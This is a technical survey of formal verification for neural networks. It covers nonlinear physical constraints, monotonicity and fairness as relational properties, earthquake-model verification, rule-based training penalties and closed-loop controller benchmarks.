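Giraud and colleagues try to reduce violations during training by adding the worst violation over the whole input range to the training loss, so the network learns both to predict good solutions and to avoid large violations. They tested two established network designs on grids with 57 to 793 buses and verified the trained networks. They report substantially smaller worst-case violations and claim to be the first to verify all operating constraints for large networks of this kind. Their guarantees are more useful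 to an operator than ml4acopf's because they are global, but they too depend on which violations the operator can accept.

An operator can check a single prediction without a verifier by inserting the predicted voltages and angles into the balance equations and calculating the violation. If the violation is too large, the operator can use a conventional solver instead. A certificate is worth the extra work when the operator needs to know in advance that this fallback will not be necessary, for example because there would be no time to run the solver. The certificate applies only to the grid whose constants are in the added layers. If a line goes out of service, the equations change and the proof no longer applies.

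### Convex-relaxable properties

Researchers began verifying nonlinear rules several years before these competitions. In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) wrote a rule as F(x, y) ≤ 0, where x is the network's input, y is its output and F may be nonlinear. They called such a rule convex-relaxable if an efficient procedure can enclose all possible combinations of x, y and F(x, y) in a convex set, which is a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

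The verifier then replaces each ReLU unit with linear bounds and looks for the largest value of F within the enclosure. This is a convex optimisation problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the true one. The method is sound but incomplete. If the maximum is below zero, the rule holds for every input in the set. If it is above zero, the verdict is "unknown", because the maximum may occur at a combination of values that the network never produces.

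Their physical example is a pendulum with friction. A network receives its horizontal position w, its height h and its angular velocity ω, and predicts all three after a short time step. The energy is

E = m·g·h + ½·m·l²·ω²,

where m is the mass, l the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. Friction removes energy, so the rule is that the energy after the step must not exceed the energy before it. Using the height instead of the angle avoids the cosine, and only the square of ω remains.

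This rule is an inequality, which makes it easier than the frictionless case and gives a stronger result over time. If the energy never rises in one step, it never rises in a thousand, provided that the pendulum stays within the verified range. When the rule is an equation with a tolerance, the errors can add up. If a model of a frictionless pendulum may gain 0.001 joules per step and takes 100 steps per second, it may gain 6 joules in a minute. A pendulum of one kilogram and one metre needs only 9.8 joules to swing from its lowest point to the horizontal.

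The inequality is also weak. A network that always predicts a pendulum hanging motionless satisfies it from every state, because a real pendulum cannot have less energy. The rule does not require the predicted position to lie on the circle w² + h² = l², so the predicted pendulum may change length. Requiring this would add another equation, which would need its own tolerance.

Qin and colleagues also considered mistakes of different severity. If a hamster is in the picture, the answer "mouse" is usually less serious than "lorry". They assign a distance d_j to each wrong label j and require the average distance, weighted by the network's probabilities, to be at most ε. The probabilities come from softmax, but multiplying by its denominator turns the condition into

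Σ_j exp(y_j)·(d_j − ε) ≤ 0,

where y_j is the network's score for label j. The verifier can enclose each exponential between its curve and a chord. With distances of 1 for "mouse" and 10 for "lorry", probabilities of 35% and 5% give an average of 0.85, so the network would satisfy the rule for ε = 1. An average can hide serious errors, however. The same rule permits a 10% probability of "lorry" if the remaining 90% is on "hamster".

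Qin and colleagues' third example is an accounting system that reads handwritten digits and adds them up. The rule limits the expected error in the total, because the accountant needs the total to be correct. They report that their method verified all three kinds of property effectively and exposed failures in models it could not verify. They noted that complete verifiers at the time handled only piecewise linear networks and had not been scaled beyond a few thousand parameters. The ml4acopf results show that verifiers have improved considerably since then, at least for local input sets.

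### Laws about derived quantities

Some physical laws relate quantities that are neither inputs nor outputs of the model. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, studied a transformer that predicts a radar signal from the positions of 53 markers on a moving person. The Doppler law says that the frequency shift is

f = 2v/λ,

where v is the speed towards or away from the radar and λ is the radar's wavelength. The model neither receives v nor returns f, so Chen and colleagues calculate v from the changing positions and take a weighted average of the frequencies in the predicted signal. They then scale the speed by various factors and compare the model's response with the law's.

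The consistency score is at most 1, and equals 1 if the two responses match at all the factors tested. It is measured on sampled movements and is not a certificate. Proving that the law holds within a tolerance would require adding both calculations to the network as layers and specifying a set of possible movements. Specifying that set is much harder than giving a range for each load on a power grid.

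### Networks that solve differential equations

A physics-informed network learns to solve a differential equation, which relates a quantity to its rate of change. Training usually penalises the network for violating the equation at sampled points. The violation can be larger between those points, so a certificate has to cover the whole range of inputs.

Take the equation y′ = −y with y(0) = 1, which describes a quantity that decays towards zero. The network returns an approximation u(t), and inserting it into the equation leaves a residual, u′(t) + u(t), which would be zero for a perfect solution. Suppose a verifier proves that the residual is never larger than r in size and that the starting value is wrong by at most s. Then the error at time t is at most

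s·e^(−t) + r·(1 − e^(−t)),

which is never more than the larger of r and s. The proof about the residual has become a certified bound on the distance from the true solution, even if nobody knows a formula for that solution.

A small residual limits the error well if the equation damps deviations but poorly if it amplifies them. The equation y′ = y amplifies them, and with y(0) = 0 its true solution is zero at all times. The function 0.001·(e^t − 1) also starts at zero and has a residual of exactly 0.001 throughout, but it reaches about 22 at t = 10. A certificate that covers only the residual can therefore give a false impression of accuracy.

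The verifier also has to bound the network's derivative. For a network with smooth units such as tanh, the derivative is a formula made of products and tanh values, and developers can add it to the network as further layers. The α,β-CROWN software can bound tanh and general computation graphs like this one. ReLU networks are a poor choice for equations with second derivatives, because their second derivative is zero wherever it exists.

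### Building the equation into the model

Instead of proving that a network nearly satisfies an equation, developers can design the model so that it always does. The simplest way is to predict all variables except one and calculate the last from the equation. If a model predicts how three power stations share the demand, and the shares must add up to 1, it can predict y₁ and y₂ and set

y₃ = 1 − y₁ − y₂.

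The equation then holds for every input in exact arithmetic, and no verifier has to check it. But errors in the other variables carry over to the last one. If three shares must sum to 1 and the model predicts 0.7 and 0.5 for the first two, the third is −0.2, which is impossible. Someone still has to prove that y₃ is never negative. This is usually easier than proving the equation, because it concerns an inequality and the additional calculation is linear.

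Another method is projection, which replaces the prediction with the nearest point that satisfies the equation. For linear equations A·y = b with no redundant rows, the projected prediction is

y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(A·y − b).

For three shares, this spreads the correction equally. The prediction (0.7, 0.5, 0.1) adds up to 1.3, so each share falls by 0.1 and the result is (0.6, 0.4, 0). If the correct answer satisfies the equation, the projection never moves the prediction further from that answer. The formula is linear in y, so developers can add it as an ordinary layer, and verifiers for ReLU networks can still process the model.

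Giunchiglia and colleagues describe similar methods for logical rules, in which a network's final layer guarantees that the output satisfies the rules. For "if shark, then fish", the layer can raise the score for "fish" to at least the score for "shark". Some of these layers work only if the rules can be ordered so that the model settles each label before using it to determine another.

Nonlinear equations are harder because they may have several solutions or none. Suppose the frictionless pendulum has a mass of one kilogram, a length of one metre and a total energy of 5 joules. A model could predict the next height and calculate the angular velocity from the energy. At a height of 0.3 metres there are two solutions, about 2.03 and −2.03 radians per second, so the model must also determine the direction of motion. At 0.6 metres there is no solution, because the potential energy would be 5.88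 joules, which is more than the total.

Projection has similar problems. A model can project a predicted position onto the circle w² + h² = l² by keeping the position's direction from the centre and correcting its distance. The centre has no single nearest point on the circle, and two almost identical predictions on either side of the centre end up on opposite sides of the circle. The projected predictions satisfy the equation, but the model is no longer robust near the centre.

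For a power grid, a model usually needs an iterative solver. In the example with one line, Newton's method improves the predicted angle δ by calculating

δ − (1000·sin δ − 200)/(1000·cos δ).

Starting from 0.2, a single step reduces the imbalance from 1.3 megawatts to about 200 watts, so a good prediction from a neural network is a useful starting point. If the town needs more than 1,000 megawatts, no angle satisfies the equation. Close to that limit, the divisor approaches zero and the steps can become very large. The equation also has a second solution at about 2.94, and a poor starting point can lead the solver there.

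The guarantee therefore depends on a proof that the solver converges to the right solution for every permitted load. Without that proof, the program has to check the remaining imbalance each time and reject the result if it is too large. This check prevents the model from returning a bad answer but may leave it without an answer. Since the solver stops after a finite number of steps, the equation again holds only within a tolerance, although often a much smaller one than the network could achieve alone.

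Rounding leaves an error even in the linear case. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in that order gives 0.9999999999999999 instead of 1. An error this small is harmless in a power grid, but a program that tests whether the sum is exactly 1 would reject the result.

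## Monotone predictions and rules that compare two inputs

A single prediction can break any of the rules for aircraft or power grids. For example, a network that outputs "clear of conflict" for a head-on intruder is wrong whatever it outputs for other encounters. It takes two predictions to break the rule that surgical risk must not fall with age. A predicted risk of 8% for a patient of 70 and 6% for a patient of 75 break it together, but only if the model's other inputs are the same for both patients.

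Researchers call a rule that compares outputs for two or more inputs a relational property or hyperproperty. Wurm writes that regulation imposes one such rule, monotonicity, in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises.

### Two copies of one network

For a network f and a risk factor i, the rule is

for all x and x′ in C, if x_i ≤ x′_i and all other inputs are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

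The verifier receives two copies of the network, one for x and one for x′, and searches for a pair with f(x) > f(x′). VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this query directly.

The two-unit network from the first section, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), rises until x = 0.5 and then stays level, so it is monotone between 0 and 1. Interval bounds cannot prove this, however finely the verifier splits the inputs. If x and x′ both lie between 0.2 and 0.21, each copy's output also lies between 0.2 and 0.21, so the ranges alone don't rule out f(x) exceeding f(x′) by 0.01. Smaller pieces shrink this gap but never close it, because some pairs always have both inputs in the same piece.

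As in the first section, splitting the ReLU units into off and on cases determines whether the rule holds. Only the second unit needs splitting, since it can be off or on in each copy of the network.

| Second unit for x | Second unit for x′ | f(x′) − f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | x′ − x, never negative |
| off | on | 0.5 − x, never negative because x is at most 0.5 |
| on | on | 0 |
| on | off | impossible, because x ≤ x′ |

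One copy would have needed two cases instead of four. With ten undecided units in each copy, adding the second copy raises the maximum from about a thousand cases to about a million. The link between the copies rules out many of these cases, as it does the one in the last row of the table.

A verifier that can bound a ReLU network's slope can check monotonicity without a second copy of the network. The network is continuous and piecewise linear, so it is monotone in an input exactly when its slope in that direction is never negative on any piece.

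*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) gives a general method for checking relational rules. The method adds a small network before the copies of the network being verified, to generate the inputs that the rule compares, and another after them, whose output is non-negative exactly when the copies' outputs obey the rule. Together these form one large network with one input, so a verifier that accepts general computation graphs can check it. For monotonicity, the first added network sorts two values of the risk factor, using identities such as max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

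Such a query is easy to get wrong, as in their formula for monotonicity. It requires the risk factor to be at least as high in the second input but does not require the other inputs to be equal. With age as the risk factor, a healthy patient of 60 could not get a lower risk than a patient of 59 with heart failure. Two patients of the same age would need identical risks, because the rule would apply in both directions, so only a model that ignores everything except age could pass. The front network can fix this by taking one patient and a second age, then copying the patient's remaining values into the second input. This also reduces the number of free inputs from 2n to n + 1.

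### Fairness as a comparison

Counterfactual fairness requires the same decision for a person and a copy of that person with a different protected attribute, such as sex. Individual fairness requires similar outputs for similar people, which Wurm points out is a Lipschitz condition. In *SMiLE*, Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025) write such rules in a single form, where limits on the difference between two inputs imply limits on the difference between their outputs.

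| Rule | Permitted difference between x and x′ | Required difference between the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | the risk factor may be higher in x′ | f(x′) is at least f(x) |
| Fairness | protected attributes may differ | at most ε in either direction |
| Global robustness | every input may differ by up to δ | at most ε in either direction |

A tolerance on scores does not guarantee equal decisions. If a bank approves loans at scores above 0.5 and the tolerance ε is 0.02, two applicants who differ only in sex can receive 0.51 and 0.49, so only one is approved. Requiring the same decision for every such pair prevents this, but then the decision cannot depend on sex at all.

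For an attribute with several values, Boetius and Leue use one copy of the network per value and require all copies to return the same class. They call this criterion overly simplistic, because a model that never receives the attribute satisfies it automatically. A bank could remove ethnic origin from the data and keep the postcode, which may carry much of the same information. The certificate would be correct, but two ethnic groups could still receive very different decisions.

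### Monotonicity in the competition benchmarks

At least two benchmarks in the 2025 competition include monotonicity rules. One is the Collins benchmark, whose networks predict the remaining life of aircraft components and have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. Kaulen and colleagues describe its monotonicity rules as local. Each rule covers shifts of 5% to 20% from one point that a script picks at random from the test data.

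If one of the two inputs is the fixed point, its output is a known number and the verifier needs only one copy of the network. But the proof then establishes less than monotonicity, even in that small region. Suppose the network predicts a life of 100 hours at the fixed point, 80 hours when a wear indicator is 10% higher, and 95 hours when it is 20% higher. Neither of the other two predictions exceeds 100, so the local rule holds, although the predicted life rises from 80 to 95 hours as the wear indicator increases.

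The other benchmark, NN4Sys, contains networks that estimate how many rows a database query will return and networks that adapt the quality of a video stream. Its monotonicity rules compare two inputs and require a larger output for the larger one. For example, a search for customers aged 20 to 40 logically cannot return fewer rows than a search for those aged 20 to 30. Kaulen and colleagues do not specify whether the rules cover all such pairs or only pairs near given points, so someone would have to inspect the individual verification query before treating a verdict of "holds" as evidence of global monotonicity.

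### How hard these rules are in the worst case

Wurm proved in September 2026 that checking a ReLU network for monotonicity or for counterfactual fairness is co-NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample to a co-NP problem, and the co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Checking that an output stays within a range is also co-NP-complete.

The proof for monotonicity is short. Wurm turns a logical formula into a network g whose output lies between 0 and 1. If the formula has no solution, g(z) is zero for every input z, and if it has one, g(z) is 1 for some z. Wurm then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and computes

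ReLU(g(z) − t).

If the formula has no solution, the network's output is always zero, so it never falls as t rises. If a solution exists, the output for some z falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1. The network is monotone in t exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast monotonicity checker would also give a fast way to decide whether a logical formula has a solution, which nobody knows how to do. The proof for counterfactual fairness treats t as the protected attribute and compares t with 1 − t.

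As Wurm acknowledges, an earlier study of rules extracted from networks had already shown the result for monotonicity. That study also found that a computer can quickly check whether a set of monotonicity rules is consistent, so experts can easily find contradictions in their own rules. Checking the model takes much more computation.

Existing verifiers can decide a rule that compares two inputs once someone adds a second copy of the network and a few layers, so in principle such a rule is no harder to verify than an ordinary one. In practice, these rules are usually harder to verify than local robustness, but only because both inputs range over the whole domain, as they would for global robustness.

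Other features of a rule do make verification harder in the worst case. The rule that every patient must have some dose that brings the risk below 10% combines "for all" with "there exists". Wurm's general result places such rules no higher than the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that most computer scientists believe become strictly harder. At least one problem of this mixed kind is that hard, namely deciding whether a small patch exists that forces a classifier to give a certain label to every image that carries it. Wurm shows that when the patch's pixels can take only finitely many values, no method can always solve this problem with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier, unless the hierarchy collapses.

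Smooth units also make verification harder. For networks with sigmoid units, checking monotonicity or counterfactual fairness is at least as hard as showing that a system of polynomial equations has no real solution. According to Wurm, this is why existing monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise linear models or are incomplete.

### Earthquake models that break physical rules

For small models, a verifier can check such rules over the entire input range. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, did this for models that predict whether the ground will slide sideways when an earthquake liquefies the soil. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, and the ground moved more than 0.3 metres at 42% of them. The models take four inputs: the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest free face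 (an open edge such as a river bank), the slope, and the peak ground acceleration, which measures the strength of the shaking in units of g.

An earlier model trained on these data had an accuracy of about 84%, but in some regions it predicted less risk when the shaking was stronger. Kumar wrote four specifications:

- A: if the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep, the model must not predict spreading.
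- B: stronger shaking must not lower the predicted risk.
- C: if the free face is more than 2.5 kilometres away and the shaking is below 0.35 g, the model must not predict spreading.
- D: the same as C, but only where the slope is below 0.1%.

Only B compares two inputs. D follows from C, and Kumar included it to see whether a model that fails C fails even on flat ground. The thresholds in A, C and D are estimates for Christchurch rather than physical laws.

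Kumar tested two kinds of model. XGBoost adds up the outputs of decision trees, 100 in this case. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up one curve for each input and one table for each pair of inputs. Both models divide the input range into finitely many boxes and return a constant on each, so the SMT solver Z3 can answer every query exactly. Each tree becomes a nested "if" that takes one branch when, for example, the shaking is below 0.42 g, and the other branch otherwise. Kumar also converted the thresholds to the 32-bit numbers that XGBoost uses, and ran every counterexample through the real model.

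| Model | Test accuracy | Proved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 82.5% | none | A, B, C, D |
| XGBoost, monotone training | 69.3% | B | A, C, D |
| EBM | 80.1% | none | A, B, C, D |
| EBM, monotone in shaking | 70.5% | B | A, C, D |
| EBM, monotone in all four inputs | 67.2% | B, C, D | A |

Some violations are very hard to find by testing. The ordinary XGBoost model breaks C at distances between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres on almost flat ground. A grid of 1.6 billion test points took 184 seconds to check and missed this region, while the solver found a counterexample in 0.19 seconds. Only four training sites meet the conditions of C, so the model had little to learn from.

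Explanations of single predictions did not reveal the problem either. Kumar used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs, on a site with groundwater at 5.65 metres. The model gave this site a 91% probability of spreading, which violates A. SHAP ranked groundwater as the least important of the four inputs. An engineer who read the explanation would have seen strong shaking and a steep slope, and would probably have found the prediction reasonable.

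Monotone training restricts the trees so that the prediction can only rise, or only fall, as a chosen input increases. Kumar applied it to groundwater depth, distance and shaking in XGBoost. The model then satisfied specification B but still violated the other three, because monotone training controls the direction of an effect but not the level of the prediction. For example, the predicted risk can fall steadily as the groundwater gets deeper and still be above 50% at 5 metres.

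Kumar proved B for this model in two ways. The direct method, with two copies of all 100 trees, took 480 seconds. Checking each tree separately took 0.6 seconds in total, and this proves B because a sum cannot fall if none of its parts does. The second method cannot disprove B, because one tree's output may fall by 0.1 where another's rises by 0.2, and the model's total output would still rise.

The EBM with all four constraints violates A at a groundwater depth of 5.003 metres, where it gives a probability of 50.3%. A solver returns any counterexample it finds, so what Kumar calls a thin margin need not be the largest violation. If the model is monotone in all four inputs, its highest prediction under the conditions of A occurs just above 5 metres, at the free face, on the steepest slope and with the strongest shaking. Running the model once at that point would show how large the violation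 can be. For any fully monotone model, a single prediction is enough to check a threshold over a box of inputs, without a verifier.

Monotone training lowered accuracy by 10 to 13 percentage points. Kumar also trained 33 variants of the models, and none combined an accuracy above 80% with full compliance, but for this larger comparison he measured only B, on 120 sampled profiles. All the test sites come from the same earthquake as the training sites, so the figures don't show which model would better predict the next earthquake.

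A loss this large may also mean that the rule doesn't suit these inputs. Stronger shaking increases the risk at any given site, but the model compares different sites that merely share the other three numbers. If the strongly shaken parts of the city had firmer soil, spreading would be rarer there, and a model that learned this would be accurate but break the rule. Similarly, if surgeons operate only on the fittest 90-year-olds, the recorded risk may be lower at 90 than at 80. As with property 2 for ACAS Xu, someone then has to decide whether to change the model, drop the rule or add the missing input.

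### Rewarding a rule during training

Developers often try to train a network to follow the rule by adding a penalty to the training loss. For monotonicity, the penalty for a pair of inputs could be max(0, f(x) − f(x′)), which is positive only when the pair breaks the rule. A differentiable logic is a general method for turning logical formulas, including those with "and" and "or", into such penalties.

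In Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, the difficulty is how to translate "and". If two conditions have penalties a and b, taking the larger one means that training corrects only the worse violation and ignores the other. Their logic, QLL, uses a smooth version of the maximum,

(1/p)·log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)),

which depends on both and exceeds the true maximum by at most (log 2)/p. A value of zero or less means that the rule holds. With p = 5 and a = b = −0.1, both conditions hold but the formula gives about 0.04, so training keeps pushing until there is a safety margin.

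One of their rules for pictures of clothing is that a classifier must not score any kind of footwear above the correct garment, or any garment above the correct footwear, when pixel values change by up to 0.1. They trained small networks with several logics, attacked them, and then ran the verifier Marabou on a random sample of test images. The figures are percentages averaged over five training runs.

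| Training | Accuracy | Withstood the attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 87.4 | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| STL | 87.2 | 99.8 | 25.8 | 35.0 |
| QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |

With DL2, an older logic, the attack succeeded on only 0.2% of images, yet Marabou found counterexamples for about 32% of its sample. One likely reason is that the DL2 penalty becomes flat once the rule holds, so an attack that relies on its slope has no direction to follow. Developers who tested such a network only with the attack would have greatly overestimated how well it obeys the rule.

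QLL considerably raised the share of images with a proof and lowered accuracy by about two points, but the results had a standard deviation of 12 points across runs. QLL helped much less with a rule about photographs of dice, which requires the classifier to report exactly one face from each opposite pair. Marabou proved this rule for 14.7% of images after training with QLL and for 6.2% after training without a penalty. Training with a penalty makes violations rarer, but only the verifier can establish where there are none. None of the rules in these experiments compares two inputs, and each proof covers only inputs close to one image.

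Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, make the verifier part of training. When it finds a counterexample, they change the output to the nearest permitted value, add the corrected example and similar ones to the training data, and train again. In their illustration, inputs of zero or less must not give a positive output, but the network returns 10 for the input −3, so they add the example (−3, 0). The process stops only when the verifier proves that the network follows the rule for every input, so it may never stop.

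Their rules also apply to one input at a time. A counterexample to monotonicity would be a pair of inputs, and the smallest correction would give both inputs the average of their two outputs.

### Monotone by construction

Developers can guarantee monotonicity without a verifier by restricting the network's weights. If no weight is negative, raising an input cannot lower any value in the next layer, and so on up to the output. If only some inputs are risk factors, developers can leave the first-layer weights on the other inputs unrestricted.

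With ReLU units, this rules out many monotone functions. A ReLU network without negative weights is convex, so its slope in any direction can increase but never decrease. It can represent a risk that grows faster and faster with age, but not one that rises and then levels off. The two-unit network is also ruled out, because it levels off at 0.5 and needs a weight of −1 to do so. Some of the designs that Francobaldi and colleagues cite therefore also change the units. A guarantee of this kind covers every input to a network of any size, but it covers only the direction of an effect, as the violations of A in the earthquake models show.

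### Training with a certified bound

SMiLE is meant to provide guarantees for a wider range of relational rules. A large network of any design computes a list of internal values, and two much simpler models calculate a lower and an upper limit for each value. The program clips the values to these limits, and a linear layer turns the clipped values into the output. The proof can leave out the large network, because the clipped values lie within the limits whatever that network computes.

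During training, a solver searches for two inputs, each with internal values inside its limits, whose outputs break the rule, and the training loss penalises each violation found. A last phase adjusts the simple models and the output layer until the solver proves that no violation remains. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns a certified upper bound on the violation.

Francobaldi and colleagues mention that ignoring the large network may enforce a rule more strictly than necessary. This is a serious problem for relational rules, because the solver chooses the internal values for the two inputs independently, even when the inputs are identical. The model therefore passes only if it would obey the rule even when the large network returned the values with the highest output for one copy of an input and those with the lowest output for the other. Monotonicity requires equal outputs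 for equal inputs, so the limits must allow only one output for each input. The large network then has no effect on the prediction, which depends only on the simple models and the linear layer. Under a fairness or robustness rule, it can change the output by at most ε.

The monotonicity experiments could hardly have revealed this loss. They used nine single-input functions of the form x + α·sin(ωx), eight of which are not monotone. All nine trained models received a certificate.

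A robustness experiment with handwritten digits shows more clearly how much accuracy can be lost. The task was to tell zeros from other digits, and the simple models were linear, so each certified classifier stays within ε of a linear function of the pixels. SMiLE's accuracy was 98.8% when each pixel could change by 0.01 and 95.9% when it could change by 0.1, compared with 99.6% for an unrestricted network. CROWN-IBP, a method designed for robustness, kept 99.6% even at 0.1, but it trains for robustness only around the training images and has to compute a separate certificate for each new image. This took 11.2 seconds for 1,000 images, while SMiLE needed 0.03 seconds because its guarantee covers every input.

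Francobaldi and colleagues tested fairness on three datasets, about reoffending, law school admission and crime rates, with race as the protected attribute. All 15 models received a certificate. The researchers report that these models were about as accurate as unrestricted networks and more accurate than those trained with CertiFair, which penalises unfairness during training but does not guarantee a limit on it.

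The strength of these certificates depends on ε, which ranged from 0.2 to 1 in log-odds for the reoffending data. Near a predicted risk of 50%, a tolerance of 0.2 lets race change the prediction by at most 5 percentage points. A tolerance of 1 allows two people who differ only in race to receive predicted risks of 38% and 62%.

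## Neural network controllers and rules about behaviour over time

A rule that a car must always stay ten metres behind the car ahead does not limit any single output of the neural network driving the first car. As with aircraft that follow ACAS Xu, whether the car obeys depends on a long series of outputs, how the car responds to them, and what the car ahead does.

A rule about behaviour over time concerns the closed loop, which is the controller together with the system it steers. The controller's output changes the state of the system, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. To follow this loop, a verifier needs both the network and a model of the system, which describes how, for example, a car or aircraft moves in response to each output.

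### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a sequence of states, one per time step, and adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not":

- "next φ": φ holds one step later.
- "always φ": φ holds now and at every later step.
- "eventually φ": φ holds now or at some later step.
- "ψ until φ": φ holds at some step, and ψ holds at every step before it.

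Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, build the basic statements from linear inequalities about the state, such as d ≥ 10. The operators can also be nested. "Always eventually φ" means that φ keeps coming true, as when a robot must keep returning to its charger. "Eventually always φ" means that φ holds at every step from some point on, as when a room must settle at a given temperature.

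A rule of the form "A until B" requires A to hold until B happens, and it also requires B to happen eventually. If a car must drive below 30 until it has passed the school, a car that parks in front of the school forever breaks the rule, because it never passes the school.

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes quantities that vary in continuous time, and its operators have time limits, such as "eventually within five seconds". It also measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or breaks a rule. *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) defines this measure so that the condition x ≥ c has the value x − c, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" therefore takes the lowest value over time and "eventually" the highest. If the gap d between two cars shrinks to 10.3 metres and then grows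 again, the rule "always d ≥ 10" has the value 0.3. The literature calls this value robustness, but it describes a single trajectory and is unrelated to local robustness.

### A gap between two cars

Suppose one car follows another, and d(k) is the gap in metres at step k. The gap shrinks by one metre per step unless the controller, a network with a single ReLU unit, brakes:

d(k+1) = d(k) + 0.5·ReLU(12 − d(k)) − 1.

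The controller does nothing when the gap is 12 metres or more, and below that it brakes harder as the gap shrinks. The gap starts between 12 and 13 metres, and the rule is "always d ≥ 10".

For a fixed number of steps, one can unroll the loop by copying the controller and the system model for each step and feeding each copy's output into the next. This gives one large network that an ordinary verifier can check. It is the usual workaround for the missing time operators in VNN-LIB. The table shows what happens if the verifier uses intervals and bounds the controller's term separately from the gap.

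| Step | Controller's term | Interval bounds on the gap | True range of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | [12, 13] | [12, 13] |
| 1 | [0, 0] | [11, 12] | [11, 12] |
| 2 | [0, 0.5] | [10, 11.5] | [10.5, 11] |
| 3 | [0.25, 1] | [9.25, 11.5] | [10.25, 10.5] |

At step three the lower bound is 9.25, which is a false alarm because it combines a gap of 10 metres with the gentle braking used at 11.5 metres. Interval arithmetic produced the same error with x − x in the first section, but in a closed loop errors also carry over from each step to the next.

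A verifier can avoid this by keeping the controller's term as a function of d. Between 10 and 12 metres the term is exactly 0.5·(12 − d), so the next gap is 0.5·d + 5. This turns [11, 12] into [10.5, 11] and then into [10.25, 10.5], which are the true ranges.

Even exact unrolling cannot prove that a rule always holds, because it covers only the unrolled steps. It also requires more computation as the number of steps grows. A controller with 300 ReLU units, the size of an ACAS Xu network, becomes a network with 6,000 units over 20 steps.

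For this rule, however, checking a single step is enough. Suppose the gap d is at least 10 metres. If d is at most 12, the next gap is 0.5·d + 5, which is at least 10. If d is more than 12, the next gap is d − 1, which is more than 11. So whenever the gap is at least 10 metres, the next gap is too, and since the gap starts at 12 or more, the rule holds forever.

The set of gaps of at least 10 metres is an inductive invariant because it contains every starting state and no step leads out of it. Checking this takes one ordinary query with one copy of the network. Finding an invariant is difficult because the set of states that obey the rule often isn't one. In a model that includes speed, a car 10.1 metres behind another and closing at 20 metres per second still obeys the rule but can no longer avoid breaking it. The invariant has to exclude such states, so it must depend on both distance and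 speed.

### The ARCH-COMP 2026 benchmarks

Differential equations describe the continuous motion of real vehicles. For each successive short period, a reachability tool computes a set that contains every state the system can be in. It alternates between bounding the network's output and bounding the vehicle's motion until the controller takes its next reading.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four such tools on twelve benchmarks. ARCH-COMP calls itself a friendly competition and does not rank the tools. In the table, a dash means the report gives no result, and asterisks mark results for a controller that adjusts its output continuously. The other tools assume the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output in between.

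| Benchmark and requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control: keep a safe distance for 5 s | proved | proved | proved* | proved |
| TORA, ReLU controller: stay in a box for 20 s | proved | proved | – | proved |
| TORA, two smooth controllers: reach a region within 5 s | proved | proved | proved* | proved |
| Unicycle: reach a region within 10 s | proved | proved | – | proved |
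| VerticalCAS: keep vertical distance for 10 steps | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 3 proved, 5 refuted | – | 2 proved, 2 refuted |
| Single pendulum: stay in a range from 0.5 to 1 s | proved | proved | refuted* | proved |
| Double pendulum, "less robust": stay in a box for 1 s | unknown | proved | – | proved |
| Double pendulum, "more robust": stay in a smaller box for 0.4 s | refuted | refuted | – | refuted |
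| Airplane: stay in a box for 2 s | refuted | refuted | – | refuted |
| Attitude control: avoid a region for 3 s | proved | proved | unclear* | proved |
| Quadrotor: reach an altitude band and stay, within 5 s | proved | proved | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking: keep to a speed limit for 40 s | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| Navigation, ordinary training: avoid an obstacle, reach a goal at 6 s | proved | proved | – | not proved |
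| Navigation, robust training: same requirement | proved | proved | proved* | proved |
| CartPole: stay balanced from 8 to 10 s | proved for a smaller start set | unknown | – | – |

For attitude control, the report lists immrax's result as falsified in one place and verified in another.

Each requirement is for the system to stay in a region, stay out of one, reach one, or do some combination of these, with a deadline of 40 seconds or less. None needs "until" or a rule that recurs forever. The organisers still distribute the specifications as a plain text file, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard format like VNN-LIB for closed loops. The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and twelve inputs.

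In the cruise control benchmark, the lead car suddenly brakes at about 2 metres per second squared. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and chooses an acceleration every tenth of a second. For five seconds, the distance must be at least

10 + 1.4·v,

where v is the following car's speed. All four tools proved this in between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

The requirement is easy to meet, though. The cars start at least 79 metres apart, the follower drives at about 30 metres per second, and the required distance is about 52 metres. By the benchmark's equations, a follower that ignored the lead car and held its speed would still be about 67 metres behind after five seconds, so it would pass. The lead car would still be moving at about 23 metres per second at that point, and the proof does not cover the rest of the braking, when a collision could happen.

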